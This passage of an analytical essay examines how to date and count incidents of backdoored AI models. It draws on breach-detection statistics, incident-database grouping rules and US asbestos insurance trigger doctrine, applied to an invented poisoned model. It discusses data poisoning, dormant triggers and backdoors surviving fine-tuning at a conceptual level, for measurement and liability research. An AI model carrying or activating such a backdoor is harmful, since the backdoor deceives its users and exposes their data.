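STIX, a format organisations use to exchange information about threats, has similar fields and a separate one for when an organisation officially opened the incident. The hypothetical developer could enter 12 October in that field and 26 October as the discovery date. In a later version of STIX, each date also has a level of precision, so an investigator who knew only the month of insertion wouldn't have to make up a day.

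### How long intruders go undetected

Investigators can calculate how long an attacker stayed hidden if they have dates for both compromise and discovery. The security company Mandiant publishes these figures every year. In its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median time before detection was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had got inside companies. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment, had a mean of 393 days, which a few very long cases could have raised.

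These numbers cover targeted attacks that Mandiant's consultants investigated in 2025. They leave out intrusions that nobody found and those that companies handled without Mandiant. They also concern computer networks, not poisoned models. Because Mandiant groups cases by the year of the investigation, the figures include attacks that began before 2025, such as any intrusion found that year after 393 days.

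The intruder told the victim about the compromise in 14 per cent of all cases and 44 per cent of ransomware cases, because ransomware gangs have to contact the victim to demand payment. Someone who has planted a backdoor in a model usually has no such reason to reveal it. The espionage figure is therefore a better comparison for backdoors than the overall median, though still a loose one.

Even the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days has more than one explanation. In the summary *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, says it probably reflects attackers' growing sophistication, especially in evading defences. The full report puts more weight on the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Espionage groups rose from 8 to 16 per cent of the attacker groups Mandiant observed, which could raise the median even if no kind of intruder had become better at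 hiding. Over the same period, the share of intrusions that organisations first detected themselves rose from 43 to 52 per cent.

Mandiant also warns that the usual 90 days of logs is too short to show how a long-hidden intruder got in. If the invented developer kept logs for 90 days, its search on 6 November would reach back only to 8 August. It would find the activation on 9 September but miss one in July, so the developer would, in good faith, record the September activation as the first. Short logs can therefore make a backdoor seem to have stayed dormant longer than it did.

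Nobody has published comparable figures for backdoored models. Until somebody does, borrowing the 14-day median to reassure a model's users would be a mistake.

### How the date makes the trend

Suppose attackers insert 80 backdoors every year, starting in year 1. Each year, including the year of insertion, auditors find half of the backdoors that are still hidden. These numbers are invented, and the rate of attack never changes. At the end of year 3, the records look like this:

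| Year of insertion | Found in year 1 | Found in year 2 | Found in year 3 | Known so far | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Year 2 | – | 40 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Year 3 | – | – | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 70 | 170 | 70 |

Auditors have had less time to find the recent cases, so dating the known cases by insertion gives 70, 60 and 40, and an analyst may conclude that attacks are declining. Dating the same 170 cases by discovery gives 40, 60 and 70, which can look like a rise in attacks because each year's finds include leftovers from earlier years. If nothing else changes, the discovery count will level off just below 80, so the false rise is worst when people have only recently started looking, as is roughly the case with AI backdoors now.

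Data breach reports differ in how they date incidents. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Hylender, Langlois et al., 2024) covers incidents that took place between 1 November 2022 and 31 October 2023. Contributors supplied data in the months before publication, which allows for some delay, but a compromise from October 2023 that stayed hidden until 2025 could not have been included.

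The Identity Theft Resource Center, which tracks data compromises in the United States, instead counts each case by the date it enters the database. This way the centre doesn't have to keep revising old totals, and the database still records the original date where known. As a result, a high count for one year may reflect many old compromises that came to light that year.

Analysts can correct for late discovery by using the growth of earlier groups to project later ones. In the table, the year 1 group went from 40 known cases to 60 after another year and 70 after two. The year 2 group has also gone from 40 to 60. If both later groups keep growing the same way, each will reach 70, and the adjusted series is 70, 70 and 70. Actuaries call this the chain-ladder method and use it for insurance claims that arrive late. Here it gives the right trend, but each total is 10 below the true 80. To reach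 80, the analyst must also assume that auditors will go on finding half of what remains.

No correction of this kind can account for backdoors that auditors never find. If attackers inserted another 20 a year that no available scanner could detect, the table would be the same and the corrected figure would still be 80.

A better scanner causes a different error. Suppose that in year 3 auditors start finding three-quarters of the hidden backdoors instead of half. They find 105 that year, and the known cases by year of insertion become 75, 70 and 60. An analyst who still assumes the old detection rate would correct these to about 86, 93 and 120, which is a steep rise even though the number of attacks was the same each year. Anyone who publishes a trend in backdoors should therefore say what detection methods people used each year. Keeping dated copies of the database also helps, because comparing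 two copies shows how much the totals for past years have grown.

Dating by activation leaves out every backdoor whose trigger never occurs. If only one in four ever fires, a complete record of activations would contain 20 of each year's 80 backdoors. That number could fall because auditors were removing more backdoors before they fired, which would be good news, or merely because attackers were choosing rarer triggers. Activations also reach the record late, as the September firing did.

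### How the unit makes the total

Suppose an attacker posts one set of poisoned pages. Three developers train models on them, and other companies adapt those models into 40 derived models that keep the backdoor. The backdoor then activates seven times across all these models. The following year, two unrelated poisonings each affect one model with no derived versions, and each backdoor activates once.

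| What counts as one incident | First year | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| A poisoning | 1 | 2 |
| A model trained on the poisoned data | 3 | 2 |
| Any model with the backdoor, including derived ones | 43 | 2 |
| A firing | 7 | 2 |

Attacks doubled, but the other three counts fell. The count of 43 is also the hardest to establish, because someone would have to test all 40 derived models before counting them. Fine-tuning often weakened the backdoors that Zhan and colleagues planted.

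Paeth and colleagues call this problem multiplicity. A chatbot with millions of users can harm thousands of people even if it rarely fails, and an editor can't write a separate entry for each. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues had proposed recording repeated events as variants of one incident if they involve the same AI system, similar causes and similar harms. Each variant would extend the incident's number, so if the first firing were incident 2000, a later one could be AIID:2000.1. If all seven firings came from one model and harmed people in similar ways, the database could hold one incident and six variants, and a researcher could truthfully report either one incident or seven events.

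However, the seven firings may not all involve the same system. Three separately trained models are hard to call one system, and a derived model may behave very differently from its parent. When the system is unknown or the mechanism differs a lot, Atherton and McGregor prefer to record separate incidents and link them. They also warn researchers that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, so firings of "the same" model in May and September may involve different versions.

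Editors could also group the firings under their rule on campaigns, which lets them treat a coordinated campaign as a single incident if the sources describe a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. But they usually prefer separate incidents when sources independently document different victims, dates or countries. They can also do both, so if one of the seven firings exposed a hospital's patient files, the database could hold one record for the campaign and another for the hospital. Adding the two would count the hospital's loss twice, so a researcher has to check the links between records before totalling them.

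Automatic grouping can record one backdoor as two events. The OECD's monitor adds news articles to an event for four days, and according to its methodology, later articles are likely to become a separate event. If the invented developer announced the backdoor on 26 October and the September theft on 6 November, the monitor might list the first as a hazard and the second as an incident. It also groups new events with existing ones that match, so it might merge the two.

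The Identity Theft Resource Center's rule for attacks through suppliers is more informative. It counts one attack, against the company that lost control of the data, and takes the number of people affected from the notices that all the affected organisations send. A backdoor database could similarly publish separate counts of poisonings, models and activations. That would take more work than publishing a single total, but readers would know what each number meant.

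### What courts decided about asbestos

US courts have argued for decades about how to date an injury that stays hidden for years. A liability policy covers a fixed period, often one year, and the insurer pays only if the injury falls within it. Asbestos disease is harder to date than an explosion because a worker may inhale fibres for years and fall ill much later, after the manufacturer has changed insurers several times.

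Insurers use "trigger" to mean the event that makes a policy apply, which is unrelated to a backdoor's trigger. Insurance Journal's *When Injuries Occur Over Time* (2026) sets out the competing theories of what counts as that event. To compare them, suppose a customer starts using the invented model on 1 May, loses files on 9 September and learns of the loss on 6 November. Suppose also that the developer changed insurers on 1 July and that both policies cover this kind of loss.

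| Theory | The policy must be in force when | Date for this customer | Insurer that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The claimant is first exposed to the harm | 1 May | Old |
| Injury-in-fact | The claimant is actually injured | 9 September | New |
| Manifestation | The claimant discovers the injury or it becomes apparent | 6 November | New |
| Continuous | Any of this is going on, from first exposure to manifestation | 1 May to 6 November | Either |

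The model was trained in February, but the customer's exposure begins only when the customer starts using it, just as a worker's exposure to asbestos begins with inhaling it.

The best-known decision is *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Keene made insulation containing asbestos from 1948 to 1972 and faced more than 6,000 lawsuits. One of its insurers argued that coverage depended only on when people were exposed to asbestos, while three others argued that it depended on when disease manifested.

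The court held that Keene had bought insurance to be free of a liability it couldn't predict. That purpose would be defeated if only exposure to asbestos, or only the appearance of disease, triggered coverage. Under an exposure rule, Keene would have no cover for a worker who inhaled asbestos before Keene was insured and fell ill after it bought a policy, even though Keene couldn't have known about the disease. Under a manifestation rule, Keene would have had to pay for every illness that appeared after the danger became widely known and insurers stopped selling adequate cover, even if the worker had inhaled the asbestos while Keene was insured.

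The court therefore held that exposure, the hidden development of the disease and its manifestation each trigger a policy. Keene could choose any of those policies and collect in full up to its limit, but couldn't add several policies' limits together for one injury. Judge Wald, who agreed only in part, would have made Keene pay a share for the years it was uninsured.

Many courts have since followed this approach. In *Westfield Insurance Company v. Sistersville Tank Works, Inc* (2023), decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia, three men had learned between 2014 and 2016 that they had cancer and blamed chemicals from a company's tanks. The company's last policy with the insurer had expired in 2010, so a manifestation rule would have left it without cover. The court adopted the continuous theory and counted sixteen jurisdictions that use it for bodily injury. It cited a survey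 in which eight states used the exposure theory and five used injury-in-fact, and it found no court that applied manifestation to bodily injury.

The West Virginia court also looked at how the insurance industry drafted its standard policy in the 1960s. The drafters considered a manifestation rule but rejected it, partly because they doubted that anyone could date manifestation precisely. They also saw that an insurer could cancel the policy after the first report of injury, leaving the insured company without cover for everyone else who had been exposed. A backdoor creates the same danger, because one customer's discovery warns the insurer about all the other customers.

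### Why the theories don't settle the date of a backdoor

Courts that choose different theories sometimes reach similar results for asbestos, because the disease develops continuously. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects “Significant Exposure To Asbestos” Trigger* (2016) describes a ruling that excess policies, which pay once other insurance runs out, apply if any bodily injury occurred while they were in force. If injury is continuous, this rule covers much the same years as the continuous theory.

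The theories give different dates for a backdoor. The invented model doesn't get worse between May and September, and the customer loses nothing until the trigger fires, so injury-in-fact gives a single day while the continuous theory gives six months. A developer who wanted the longer period could point out that the *Keene* court declined to rely on evidence of microscopic lung damage and found it enough that exposure was part of a process that ended in disease. The new insurer might welcome that argument, because the old insurer would then share the bill. The old insurer would answer that inhaled asbestos starts a process in the body, whereas a dormant backdoor does nothing unless somebody supplies the trigger. That difference is real, and *Keene* doesn't settle how it affects coverage.

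None of the four theories helps with the variant in which the trigger never fires. Each works backward from an injury for which somebody is claiming money, and in that variant no customer has been injured.

Courts also chose theories for reasons that don't apply to a database. The West Virginia court relied on the rule that judges read ambiguous wording against the insurer who wrote it. The D.C. Circuit noted that "injury" serves a different purpose in workers' compensation, health insurance and time limits for lawsuits, so definitions from those fields were of little help. In health insurance, courts had used manifestation to protect people who were already ill without knowing it when they bought a policy. In *Keene*, the same wish to protect the policyholder led to the continuous theory instead.

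The continuous theory works well for sharing a loss among insurers, but it would distort a count of new attacks. If a database listed each of the 170 known backdoors from the earlier example in every year it was live, the yearly figures would be 70, 90 and 70, which makes 230 entries for 170 backdoors. Those figures would better show how many compromised models were in use each year, although they would still omit the undiscovered ones. Exposure is the right basis for deciding which customers to warn, since anyone who used the model may have encountered the trigger. Injury-in-fact suits a count of harm. Manifestation suits time limits for lawsuits, because people can't sue over an injury they don't know about.

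Some insurers avoid having to date the injury by selling "claims-made" policies, which cover claims that arrive while the policy is in force, whenever the injury happened. Policies for cyber risks often work this way. The date of a claim is easy to prove, but the developer must still have cover when the claim arrives. If the customer waits until 2028 to claim, an insurer that read about the backdoor in 2026 may have excluded it by then.

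### One occurrence or many

Insurance policies often set a deductible and a limit for each "occurrence", so insurers and their customers also disagree about how many occurrences a slow injury involves. The policy in the West Virginia case counted ongoing or repeated exposure to largely the same hazards as an accident, and therefore as an occurrence. That wording suggests that repeated exposures can be a single occurrence, but it leaves unclear which people's exposures to group together. In asbestos cases, some courts have treated a manufacturer's decision to sell the product as one occurrence, and others have counted each worker's exposure separately.

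The seven firings would raise the same dispute. Suppose the developer's policy has a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $1 million per occurrence, with no yearly cap:

| Loss from each firing | Insurer pays if the poisoning is one occurrence | Insurer pays if each firing is an occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $1 million | $1.4 million |
| $80,000 | $460,000 | Nothing |

If the losses were large, the developer would argue for seven occurrences, because each has its own coverage limit. If they were small, it would argue for a single occurrence, because no single firing causes a loss above the deductible. The insurer would argue the opposite in each case.

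Many policies also cap the total they pay in a year. One policy in *In re the Liquidation of Midland Insurance*, a case about a company that sold asbestos products, had a yearly limit of $3 million, and another provided up to $20 million above that. Once losses reach such a cap, the policy pays nothing more for extra occurrences in the same year, and the parties have more reason to argue about which year the injury belongs to. So a count of occurrences from an insurance dispute is poor evidence of how many attacks took place, unless the reader also knows the terms of the policy.
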